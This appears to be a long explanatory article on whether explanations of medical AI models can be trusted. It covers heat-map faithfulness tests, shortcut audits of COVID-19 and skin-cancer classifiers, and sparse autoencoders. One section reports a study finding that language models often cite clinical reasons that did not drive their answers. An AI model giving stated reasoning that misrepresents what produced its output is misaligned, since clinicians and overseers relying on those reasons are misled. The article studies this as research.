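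Afdideh and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They used historical records of 20,336 patients, a deliberately ordinary model and limits chosen for illustration. The preprint's sepsis rules also leave a gap, because a shift in 80% of the inputs would by itself trigger neither extra monitoring nor the alarm. The researchers also acknowledge that their method only partly detects changes in how the inputs relate to the disease. A new treatment could cause such a change even if patients' measurements on arrival looked the same.

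### Objections to relying on trials

A trial's result is an average. Screening in the AI group of MASAI missed about one cancer in five, but a radiologist can't use that figure to work out whether she is looking at one of them. Cinà and colleagues argue that an explanation can help with an individual patient if the data come from a medical record. If SHAP names a patient's body mass index and glucose as the main reasons for a score, the clinician knows what those entries mean. She may also notice that the model treated a laboratory result she finds worrying as harmless. This is an advantage over a heat map, although the credit SHAP gives each entry still depends on the baseline and on how the method handles correlated entries.

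After a trial, hospitals also buy new scanners, treat different patients and revise their procedures. Cinà and colleagues note that trials often go out of date or enrol unrepresentative patients. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) proposes that hospitals repeat the validation on their own patients and adjust the model as needed, though this may cost more than validating it once. Repeated testing answers most of this objection, but the results can take a long time to arrive. A screening programme, for example, has to wait up to two years to count its interval cancers.

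The comparison with drugs has another weakness. London cites the high failure rate of new drugs as evidence that medical theories are unreliable. Cinà and colleagues cite the same rate as a reason not to start many trials of models whose workings nobody knows. They want developers to use explanations to discard implausible models first. The asthma rule supports their argument, because reading it exposed the pneumonia model's fault without putting anyone at risk. A trial that let the model decide on admissions might also have exposed it, but only after hospitals had sent patients with asthma home.

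Finally, a clinician may need grounds to overrule the tool. Cinà and colleagues compare AI to radiography machines, which hospitals let only specialists operate because someone has to recognise when the machines go wrong. They fear that clinicians who can't question a model will merely carry out its instructions. But the anaesthesiologists who tested Prescience saw its explanations and were still more likely to be wrong than right when they departed from its estimate. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against unexplained models that act autonomously, but not against unexplained medical AI as a whole.

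Other philosophers argue that London's phrase "lethal prejudice" could apply instead to a preference for opaque models. A diagnosis benefits patients only if physicians interpret it correctly and patients accept it, so a less accurate model that people understand could produce better health. A randomized trial comparing patients' outcomes under the two kinds of model could settle this by London's own standard.

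### The proposal to move beyond explainable AI

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026), by a group of nearly 50 that includes Ghassemi, extends the case for testing beyond medicine. Like Rudin, the group holds that no explanation can match an opaque model completely, and concludes that every explanation of one is either unfaithful or not known to be faithful. They want qualified experts to check outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify how well a system performs without making claims about how it works. This is a position paper, and its argument alone can't show that certification would protect patients better.

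They criticize post-hoc explanations that aim to win users' trust, but they exempt interpretable models and accept that explanation tools help with debugging. Cinà and colleagues agree that developers should use a simple, readable model whenever possible. They also say that thorough evaluation should be the default for every model, and that explanation methods may not be mature enough for guidelines to require them.

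Both sides think explanations are useful for checking models. In a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and bias. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) applies this to a simulated sepsis tool, with regular audits to check whether the features that drive its predictions have changed. AEGIS similarly uses SHAP to measure how heavily a model depends on a few features.

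Researchers still disagree about whether clinicians should see an explanation when deciding about an individual patient. Cinà and colleagues expect better methods and training to make such explanations useful, while Afroogh and colleagues would stop using post-hoc explanations to build trust. Experiments with clinicians can test who is right, and Ghassemi's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later ran one in dermatology.

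## Do explanations show what the model used?

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a cloudy patch in the left lower lung, but the heat map colours the right shoulder. The map may be unfaithful because the model responded to the patch, or it may be faithful because the model responded to something at the shoulder. A radiologist can't tell which by looking at the map. A map that covers the patch leaves a similar doubt, so agreement with a radiologist shows only that the map is plausible.

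Developers still mistake agreement with radiologists for faithfulness, which is whether an explanation shows what the model used. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the company Harrison.ai, checks how often the regions its model attends to match boxes drawn by radiologists, and calls the result a "fidelity score". To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the model or its input and observe the effect.

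### Scrambling the model

If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on everyday photographs and other standard images. They replaced a network's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the map at each stage. They compared the maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

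Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the network was scrambled. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because it produced almost the same map for a scrambled network as for a trained one. Guided Grad-CAM, the sharper version that Selvaraju and colleagues had used to bring out the tiger cat's stripes, also failed. Its convincingly crisp outlines resemble those from an edge detector, which marks boundaries in any picture without using a trained model.

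With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative attributions broke down almost as soon as the scrambling began, but a bird remained recognisable in the map long afterwards. The method multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the outline of the picture remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such networks do no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. A similar map could highlight a believable region of a CT scan even if the model had learned nothing about the disease.

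Neither passing nor failing the test is conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task and the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the researchers used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Passing shows only that a method's maps depend on the trained parameters, not that they are accurate.

A recent study shows that passing a randomization test can mean little for a diagnosis. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH chest X-rays. One was a DenseNet-121, the same design as CheXNet, and the other was a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another. When they scrambled only the final layer, the rank correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM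 maps was 0.03 for the DenseNet and −0.13 for the transformer, so both passed the test.

For the DenseNet, the link between map and score is even closer than this test requires. Its last step averages each feature map over its Z cells, multiplies each average by a weight and adds the results:

y = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ = b + (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ ]

The bracket on the right is the value of one cell in the class activation map. Grad-CAM reproduces this map for such networks, except for its scale and the negative values, which it blanks out. If the map had four cells with the values 6, 2, −1 and 1, their average would be 2, and the score would be 2 plus the constant b. Chapagai and colleagues point out that the map is an exact rearrangement of the score. This is true for false alarms as well as correct ones, so the map can't serve as independent evidence that the score is right.

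The explanation is also exact only for the last layer. Each cell in that layer draws on a wide area of the film, and the earlier layers have already turned the pixels into patterns that nobody has named. Researchers have to alter the pixels under a coloured region to find out whether they mattered.

### Deleting what the map highlights

In a deletion test, the software covers the region that the map marks as most important and runs the model again. The score should fall further than it does when the software covers a random region of the same size. Take the X-ray that scored 0.87 for pneumonia, and suppose the heat map highlights the metal token in the corner. The invented results below come from covering 2% of the film each time:

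| Region covered | New score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Token highlighted by the map | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Cloudy patch outlined by a radiologist | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Random regions (average) | 0.84 | 0.03 |

To test whether a map shows what the model used, researchers often cover more and more of the image, in the map's order of importance, and record how quickly the model's score falls. If the model relied on a token in the image and hardly used the patch the radiologist marked, a map that highlights only the token passes the test, even though it disagrees completely with the radiologist.

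Covering part of an X-ray to test whether the model used it can mislead, because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. A pale rectangle over the lung might raise the score because it resembles pneumonia, while a black one might lower it because it resembles air. The test can also miss evidence that the model used. If both lungs show pneumonia and either one is enough for a high score, covering one lung at a time changes the score little, and a researcher who never covered both together would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

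Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested models that answer questions about chest X-rays. In 452 cases, they hid the region that radiologists had marked. This changed 33.5% of the correct answers from MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical model from Google, and 17.5% of those from the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-32B. Covering a comparable part of the chest also changed roughly 10% to 15% of answers in models that used the image, so the mask itself caused part of the effect.

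Hiding the marked region rarely changed these models' answers, but that doesn't show that they mostly ignore the disease. Lotfinia and colleagues also tested a reference model that works from the image alone, and only 6.3% of its answers changed. That model can't have taken its answers from the wording of the question, so either it found enough evidence outside the marked region, whether real signs or shortcuts, or the masks lowered its scores without reversing its answers. Hiding an enlarged heart changed just 1% of its answers, perhaps because a mask as large as the heart still reveals the heart's size. The researchers also hid irrelevant regions and swapped images, and they concluded that three of the nine systems they examined ignored the image.

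Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by establishing what a model used before they judge the map. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) uses only X-ray questions for which interventions have identified the evidence behind the model's answer. Across six models, 11 attribution methods often failed to find that evidence. This result shows more directly than any comparison with radiologists that maps can be unfaithful, although it covers only the questions where the evidence could be identified.

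### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Most medical studies have nevertheless compared heat maps with outlines. Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar (who had worked on CheXNet) and their colleagues published the best-known of these studies in 2022. According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, they tested seven heat-map methods on ten conditions visible in chest X-rays, and the maps located the abnormalities consistently less well than radiologists did. In Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*, Rajpurkar concluded that such maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions.

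Chapagai and colleagues used the same kind of benchmark four years later. They counted a hit when the brightest point of the map fell inside the radiologists' outline. Across 520 findings, the hit rate was 57.5% for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists asked to mark a single point.

The two networks had almost the same diagnostic accuracy, with average AUCs of 0.847 and 0.837 at the training hospital, but the transformer had a lower hit rate. Its Grad-CAM maps agreed poorly with those from LIME and SHAP on how much of the attribution fell on the chest, while LIME and SHAP largely agreed with each other. Chapagai and colleagues therefore consider Grad-CAM a weak method for the transformer. Grad-CAM probably caused at least some of the transformer's misses.

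In other cases, the problem is more likely to lie in the model. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) examined vision-language models, which take in both images and text. None of its mapping methods put more than 22% of a map's total weight inside the radiologists' outlines. For MedGemma, the maps covered slightly less of the correct boxes than of boxes placed at random. Ordinary X-ray classifiers did clearly better than chance on the same measures, so the images and the scoring did not cause the poor results. The paper also cites earlier work in which another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it had only the text. A map that highlighted the lesion would be misleading for such a model, because a faithful map would be nearly blank.

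Developers can't simply fix this by training a model on data about where radiologists look. *CheXthought* (2026) added such data to a chest X-ray model's training and compared the model's Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' visual attention on 300 new films. The average correlation fell from 0.083 to −0.004. Either the added data barely changed how the model used the image, or Grad-CAM didn't show the change.

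A plausible map also does not show that the answer is right. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether correct alarms had more concentrated maps than false ones. For the DenseNet at the training hospital, map concentration separated correct from false alarms with an AUC of 0.484, no better than guessing. The distance of the model's score from the alarm threshold, which can be calculated without a map, reached an AUC of 0.646. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the maps carried some information, with an AUC of 0.618, but the score was again better, at 0.685.

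### The Hyderabad study

A map can also match a radiologist's outline without depending on the patient's film. An enlarged heart is always in roughly the same place, so a fixed template that colours the middle of the chest would score well on every case. The DenseNet's maps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the training hospital, but in Hanoi they hit only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening, a change in the lining of the lung.

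Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad examined this problem in a study accepted by the medical imaging conference MICCAI for 2026. The New Indian Express reports that they compared the heat maps of four vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5) with radiologists' markings on thousands of public chest X-rays. According to iXBT's *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), the maps were no more accurate on typical cases than simple templates based on the average location of each disease. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located the finding in a way that clearly depended on the X-ray, but only on unusual cases.

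When the researchers removed diagnostic information, the models located disease less well. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggests that a model may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the map. A model that diagnoses pleural effusion could colour the base of the lung because fluid usually collects there. The drop alone doesn't prove this, since a radiologist who knows which disease to look for also searches the likely places and may find it sooner. The template result makes Faizan's explanation more convincing, because a model that searched the film should have done better than an average location. The newspaper gives no figure for the drop, so it's hard to judge how much the maps depended on the diagnosis.

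Two radiologists also rated the maps for 124 cases and preferred MedGemma's, although MAIRA-2's overlapped more with the marked regions. MAIRA-2 had an advantage on overlap because its developers designed it to attach boxes to the findings it reports (*MAIRA-2*, 2024). The Hyderabad researchers think the radiologists may have liked broader maps because the surrounding tissue helps them judge the extent of a disease. Plausibility therefore has no single measure, and neither the overlap nor the ratings could show what the models had used.

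### Whether the stated reasons mattered

Written reasons allow a similar deletion test, with words in place of pixels. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, a preprint from September, gave six language models 150 questions from a collection based on the US medical licensing examination. Each model answered the question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the concept as having driven it:

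faithfulness score = (cited concepts whose removal changed the answer) / (all cited concepts)

Bolla and colleagues measured the share of concepts cited by a model whose removal changed its answer. A model that cited fever, cough, low oxygen, age and smoking would score 1/5 if only removing low oxygen changed its answer. They report an average of 23.3%, though their breakdown by correct and incorrect answers implies about 25%. The share was 19.2% for symptoms (156 concepts) and 31.8% for anatomical terms (170 concepts), but the rule-based program that sorted the concepts may have misclassified some.

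The score averaged 21.2% when the answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. Models that gave the same answer in repeated runs also tended to score lower. Bolla and colleagues think the models often reach correct answers through stable shortcuts and then give plausible clinical reasons for them.

Low scores on this test may have a less alarming explanation, which is that the test can miss clues the model used. Patients usually have several signs of the same disease. If a model uses fever, cough and low oxygen, and any two are enough for its answer, removing one never changes that answer, so the model scores zero even though it used all three. Easy questions probably contain many such overlapping clues, so answers to them would be correct and consistent but appear unfaithful. The researchers acknowledge that overlapping clues and the model's background knowledge can hide a concept's influence.

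Errors in the other direction are also likely, because the preprint describes no control for answers that change by chance. A model that is unsure may switch answers after any disturbance, and the test would credit whichever concept the researchers had just removed. Unsure models are also wrong more often and less consistent, so this too would produce the pattern that Bolla and colleagues found. Their own data give a rough idea of the size of the problem, because they also had each question paraphrased without, in principle, changing its medical content:

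| Model | Answers changed by removing a cited concept | Answers changed by paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

For the last three models, harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept the model had cited as a reason. Paraphrasing alters more of the text than deletion, so it isn't an exact control. Still, these models' scores can't show that any cited concept mattered. A better test would repeat the unaltered question, remove details the model had not cited, and remove several cited concepts together.

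The preprint's worked example raises another doubt. A newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini predicts low parathyroid hormone. The researchers count "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" among the concepts that drove the answer, but neither term appears in the case as printed. The model inferred both from the case, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. If these two concepts were not counted, the score would fall from three out of five to one out of three.

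Bolla and colleagues also warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation, because pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. However, the concepts cited by a single model also overlapped by only 3% to 14% from one run to the next, even though its written reasoning stayed fairly similar. The overlap measure probably counts different wordings of a concept as different concepts.

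The percentages are therefore too uncertain to use as rates of unfaithful reasoning, and examination questions are tidier than hospital records. But the study does show that when a model cites a symptom, a clinician can't infer that the answer would have been different without it. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, extend this kind of testing to chest X-rays, where a model may describe an image in its written steps but hardly use it to reach an answer.

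### What an interpretable model guarantees

With an interpretable model for patient records, researchers can see how each entry affects the output without these experiments, because the explanation is the calculation. This holds even when entries carry overlapping information. In the PISA risk score, for example, each affected lymph node adds exactly one point, whatever else is in the record.

An explanation can faithfully describe a calculation that is medically unsound, as the asthma rule showed. Readers also can't tell from a readable formula whether an input means what its name suggests. For example, a laboratory value may partly reflect which patients the doctors chose to test.

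For images, an explanation is guaranteed to show what the model used only for the part of the model that people can read. Borra, Dey and colleagues note in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) that models simple enough to trace from input to output often lack the capacity for complex scans. Prototype networks and concept models add up readable scores, but opaque layers still compute those scores, and concept leakage can make even the score for a named concept misleading.

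Researchers who build interpretable image models still have reason to test them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces HiT, a vision transformer designed to show how much each patch of an image contributes. Its developers scrambled its layers, following Adebayo and colleagues, and the maps of these contributions changed substantially. They would also have to alter the image to learn whether a patch mattered because of the disease or because of a ruler beside it.

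## Can explanations expose a faulty model before it reaches patients?

An explanation that is too weak to support a decision about one patient can still be useful to an auditor, who checks a model before a hospital uses it. A radiologist reading a heat map has one patient and little time, but an auditor can look at thousands of images, run the model as often as necessary, and alter the images to see what happens. Suppose a heat map colours the corner of a film by chance 5% of the time. In 200 films, chance would produce about 10 such maps, so an auditor who finds 60 has good reason to check what is in the corner.

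Checking more films doesn't correct a method such as guided backpropagation, which could outline the ribs in all 200 films whatever the model had learned. Auditors therefore treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing the image. They also need to identify what the explanation highlights, because a developer can cover up a marker but can do little if told only that a corner of the image matters.

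### The COVID-19 X-ray audit

Early in the pandemic, researchers published many models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of the AIMS Lab, examined how such models worked. DeGrave also described the audit in a 2024 dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*. The team rebuilt the models from published descriptions. Because chance affects training, one description can produce many different models. The team made and audited hundreds, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*. Their main network had the same design as CheXNet.

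The usual training data invited shortcuts. Developers had taken COVID-positive films from a collection of journal figures and web images, and negative films from the NIH. Any difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore predicted the label perfectly. The auditors copied this arrangement with 408 positive films and 112,120 negative ones. They also built a second dataset from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts. They then tested each model on new films from its own sources and on the other dataset:

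| Training data | AUC on films from the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Journal figures and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first model lost about half of its advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.5), and the second lost about 60%. The negative films from Valencia came from one hospital, while the positive ones came from several hospitals and a different period. These differences were apparently enough to create shortcuts.

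The fall remained when the auditors counted a Valencian film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the Valencian cases might have been harder to detect. Journals tend to print striking cases, while many of the Valencian patients had a positive laboratory test but perhaps nothing visible on the film. Nine other network designs, three of them built specifically for COVID-19, showed the same fall.

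To find out which parts of the films the models were using, the auditors drew heat maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that replaces the black baseline with many real films, here COVID-negative ones, so the maps can also highlight dark areas. The maps sometimes coloured the lungs, but they also often coloured the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the arrows printed on journal figures, and the edges of the film.

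To see what mattered about the edges, the auditors also trained networks to redraw films. One network, G, turned negative films into ones that looked positive, and another, F, did the reverse. For each direction, a third kind of network tried to tell redrawn films from real ones, and G and F improved by fooling it. A penalty kept the redrawn films close to the originals:

penalty = average of |F(G(x)) − x| + average of |G(F(y)) − y|

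The film x is negative and y is positive. The penalty is low only if redrawing a film in one direction and then back restores it, so G and F must preserve most of the patient's anatomy. The redrawn films had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also had different side markers and brightness at the borders.

G and F learned from the films without any input from the classifiers, so their changes show what a model could use. DeGrave and colleagues then ran the classifiers on the redrawn films and found that the predictions reliably switched. The changes must therefore have included most of what the classifiers relied on, but this test could not distinguish the effect of changes to the lungs from the effect of changes to the lettering.

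Editing the films by hand showed that side markers and shoulder position affected the model's predictions. The auditors swapped the side markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative film. The negative film's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, a change in probability from about one in a million to almost 50%. Only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised it more. The positive film's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, more than in any of 1,000 random swaps, although the model still gave it a probability of nearly 99%. In another negative film, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive films, raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120. Both effects held up in a random sample of films.

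### What testing at other hospitals would have caught

External validation had already shown that these models were faulty before anyone made a map. A hospital that relied on it alone would have known that the AUC fell to 0.76, but not why. It might also have assumed that the remaining performance came from signs of disease, when some of it probably came from shortcuts that worked in both datasets. In both, a higher share of men than of women had COVID-19, and positive and negative patients were positioned differently. The auditors found that the same kind of network could identify a patient's sex on external films with an AUC of about 0.95 or better.

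That result shows that the COVID-19 models could have used the information, but not that they did. DeGrave's conclusion that only a minority of their performance came from real signs of COVID-19 is a judgement, not a measurement. Still, it identifies a weakness in relying on tests alone, because a shortcut that works at two hospitals may fail at a third.

Finding a shortcut doesn't fix the model either. When the auditors cropped the films to the central 75% to remove the lettering, accuracy at other hospitals did not improve, probably because the models could still use other shortcuts. Better data helped more. A model trained on positive and negative films from the same hospitals and the same period, with about a twentieth as many images as the earlier Valencian model, reached an AUC of 0.80 on outside films, compared with 0.70 for the Valencian model. Its AUC on films from its own hospitals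 was 0.79, so testing it there no longer overstated its performance.

Several developers of the original models had checked heat maps and noticed nothing wrong, but they had reported on only one to three films each. If a shortcut is visible in 30% of maps, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of three randomly chosen maps will show it. DeGrave recommends examining a sample large enough to represent the whole dataset and distrusting high accuracy without external validation. In the 2020 preprint, the auditors call explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use. Their own results support a more modest claim, since testing at other hospitals revealed the fault and the explanations helped trace its causes.

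### How auditors examined five skin-cancer classifiers

The same laboratory next worked with dermatologists, including Roxana Daneshjou of Stanford, to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless moles that resemble it. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023) examines two academic models, DeepDerm and ModelDerm; two smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection; and the team's own simplified version of the winning entry in a 2020 competition. The team used both ordinary photographs and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers.

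The auditors used counterfactual images. For each classifier and each type of image, they trained a generator to redraw a photograph in two versions, one that the classifier would call benign and one malignant. Unlike the generators in the COVID-19 audit, these were trained using the classifier's scores, so they learned what changed its answer. The training rewarded versions that looked realistic, stayed close to the original and produced the desired score. In an older form of the technique, the generator could also change things that had no effect on the classifier. The auditors altered the training to discourage this, because a dermatologist could not tell such changes from the ones that affected the classifier.

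The auditors then discarded pairs that didn't change the classifier's answer or had visible flaws. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of the remaining images in random order, without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then wrote down every difference they saw.

Finally, the auditors counted how often each feature was stronger in the malignant version and how often it was stronger in the benign one. If one count was at least twice the other, they assigned the feature that direction. Suppose the dermatologists see a difference in hair in 50 of 100 pairs. If the malignant version has more hair in 40 of them and the benign version in 10, hair counts as pointing to melanoma. If the split is 30 to 20, hair has no clear direction.

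### Sound and unsound features

The audit found both medical knowledge and probable shortcuts in the classifiers, as DeGrave reports:

| Feature | What it pointed to | Medical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Darker mole | Melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Dermatologists use it the same way |
| More colours in the mole | Usually melanoma | Dermatologists use it the same way |
| Irregular network of pigment | Melanoma, in three classifiers | Dermatologists use it the same way |
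| Blue-white veil over the mole | Melanoma, mainly in the competition model | A specific sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Varied by classifier | Possibly a sign of sun damage |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes melanoma in photographs | None found |
| Pink tint | Benign for DeepDerm, melanoma for Scanoma | None found; fits a change in lighting or camera settings |
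| Darker surrounding skin | Melanoma, in ordinary photographs | None found |

A darker mole was the most common difference for every classifier. ModelDerm's use of it was unusual, probably because its developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs. The darker surrounding skin is harder to interpret, because the generator sometimes darkened only the rim of the mole, in effect enlarging it, and sometimes darkened the skin throughout the image. Darkening all the skin raises the question of whether a classifier gives more false alarms to patients with darker skin, but answering it would require comparing real patients.

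The counts don't measure how much each feature affects a model's score. A feature may appear often because it applies to many moles or because the generator draws it easily. The dermatologists could also have missed a faint change that had a large effect on the score. The auditors checked one feature separately by shifting the colour of 20,260 images with a fixed formula. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's melanoma scores and raised Scanoma's, which agrees with the counterfactual images. The auditors had no comparable way to add an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

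Sound features did not guarantee accuracy. Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more like melanoma, yet other classifiers detected real melanomas better. None of the five performed satisfactorily on photographs that included diverse skin tones and rare diseases and that no developer had used for training. An audit of this kind can't replace a test of accuracy, but it can identify what to repair, and Stanford HAI reports that the team hopes it will give developers the chance to make those repairs.

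Generators have improved since. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes counterfactual images of the retina made by a diffusion model, which creates a picture by removing noise step by step. Eye specialists could hardly distinguish them from real images. Realistic images make the changes easier to name, but they don't prove that each change affected the score.

### Tracing errors to concepts with MONET

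Dermatologists need a lot of time to describe thousands of images. MONET, which Kim and colleagues published in 2024, describes them automatically. According to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*, it learned from 105,550 pairs of images and texts taken from PubMed and textbooks. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each text. Training brings the lists of matching pairs closer together and moves the others apart. An auditor can then type "purple ink" and score every image by how closely its list matches the phrase's. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that dermatologists confirmed MONET's labels and that MONET did better than models trained on hand-labelled images.

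With such labels, an auditor can look for concepts that are common among a classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 8% of all images but on 30% of those that score high for purple ink. The ink may be misleading the classifier, or surgeons may mark the moles that are hardest to diagnose. To tell which, investigators must change the ink but not the mole. DeGrave describes a study that did this with a skin-cancer classifier approved for use in Europe. The investigators compared its output before and after they drew on patients' skin with surgical ink, and found that it relied partly on the marking.

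MONET can score any concept that an auditor thinks of and that its training texts describe. It could still miss a shortcut that has no name in the medical literature.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Auditors of the COVID-19 models had reason to suspect the lettering, because Zech and colleagues had already described the metal token. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens without such a hint. They planted shortcuts in three sets of images, including hand X-rays from which a model estimates the maturity of a child's bones. In one version, they pasted a hospital tag onto every film of a child before puberty. In others, they added stripes or blurred the background. They confirmed that a model relied on the tag by pasting it onto other films:

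spurious score = (films that switch to "before puberty" once they carry the tag) / (untagged films that the model had placed in another class)

They called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the shortcuts and sound if it was below 0.1 for all of them. They then compared heat maps by a measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

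| Method | Faulty model, tagged films: similarity to a map of the tag alone | Untagged films: similarity between faulty and sound models | Sound model, tagged films: similarity to a map of the tag alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the auditor looked at the right films (first column), but they also highlighted it when the model ignored it, so the risk of false alarms was high (last column). This is why the COVID-19 audit needed the marker swaps.

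The middle column represents an auditor who sees only untagged films. With guided backpropagation, the faulty model's maps looked much like a sound model's. With the other methods they differed, but an auditor usually has no sound model for comparison. A map also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the film. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to measure these differences and argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all. A measurable difference is evidence that the explanations carry some trace of the shortcut, but a person still has to notice that trace and work out what it means.

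Blur was the hardest shortcut to detect, and none of the heat-map methods reliably revealed it, even when the researchers knew it was there. A concept test, which measures how a model's output responds to a feature that the auditor defines with examples, detected the tag and the stripes but also had trouble with blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who weren't warned about shortcuts gave the faulty model a median of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who were warned, only the group given concept tests rejected it, with a median of 2.

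DeGrave accepts that attempts to use explanations often miss severe faults, and attributes this to small samples, heat maps that show only location, and a lack of medical expertise. The skin-cancer audit addressed all three problems and found a colour tint that, like blur, affects the whole image. Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactual images, so their results are not direct evidence against that audit. But the auditors had no list of the true shortcuts to check their findings against, so they can't say how many they missed.

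Researchers can also search the data for shortcuts without explaining any model. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, each "detective" is a network trained to respond to one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate COVID-positive films from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections compiled by medical professionals. The method works well for blur, but someone must first think of blur and train a detective for it.

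### Looking inside a model with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders may reduce the need to guess in advance. A layer of an image network describes each image with a list of numbers, and a single number can respond to several unrelated things, such as a pacemaker and an enlarged heart. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. A typical version learns by minimising

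‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Here x is the original list, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it from the longer list, and λ is the penalty for each feature that is not zero. The penalty encourages the program to use a separate feature for each recurring pattern, so that the pacemaker and the heart end up in different entries. *PSF-Med* (2026) applies an autoencoder with about 16,000 features to a layer of MedGemma. Only about 77 features are active for each piece of text or image that the model processes, but they account for 99.46% of the variation in the layer.

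The features come without names. To name one, a researcher can look for what the images that activate it most strongly have in common, or have a language model do this. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) used MedGemma to name the features of a chest X-ray model. They found that the features were easier to interpret than the model's original numbers and more often responded to a single thing.

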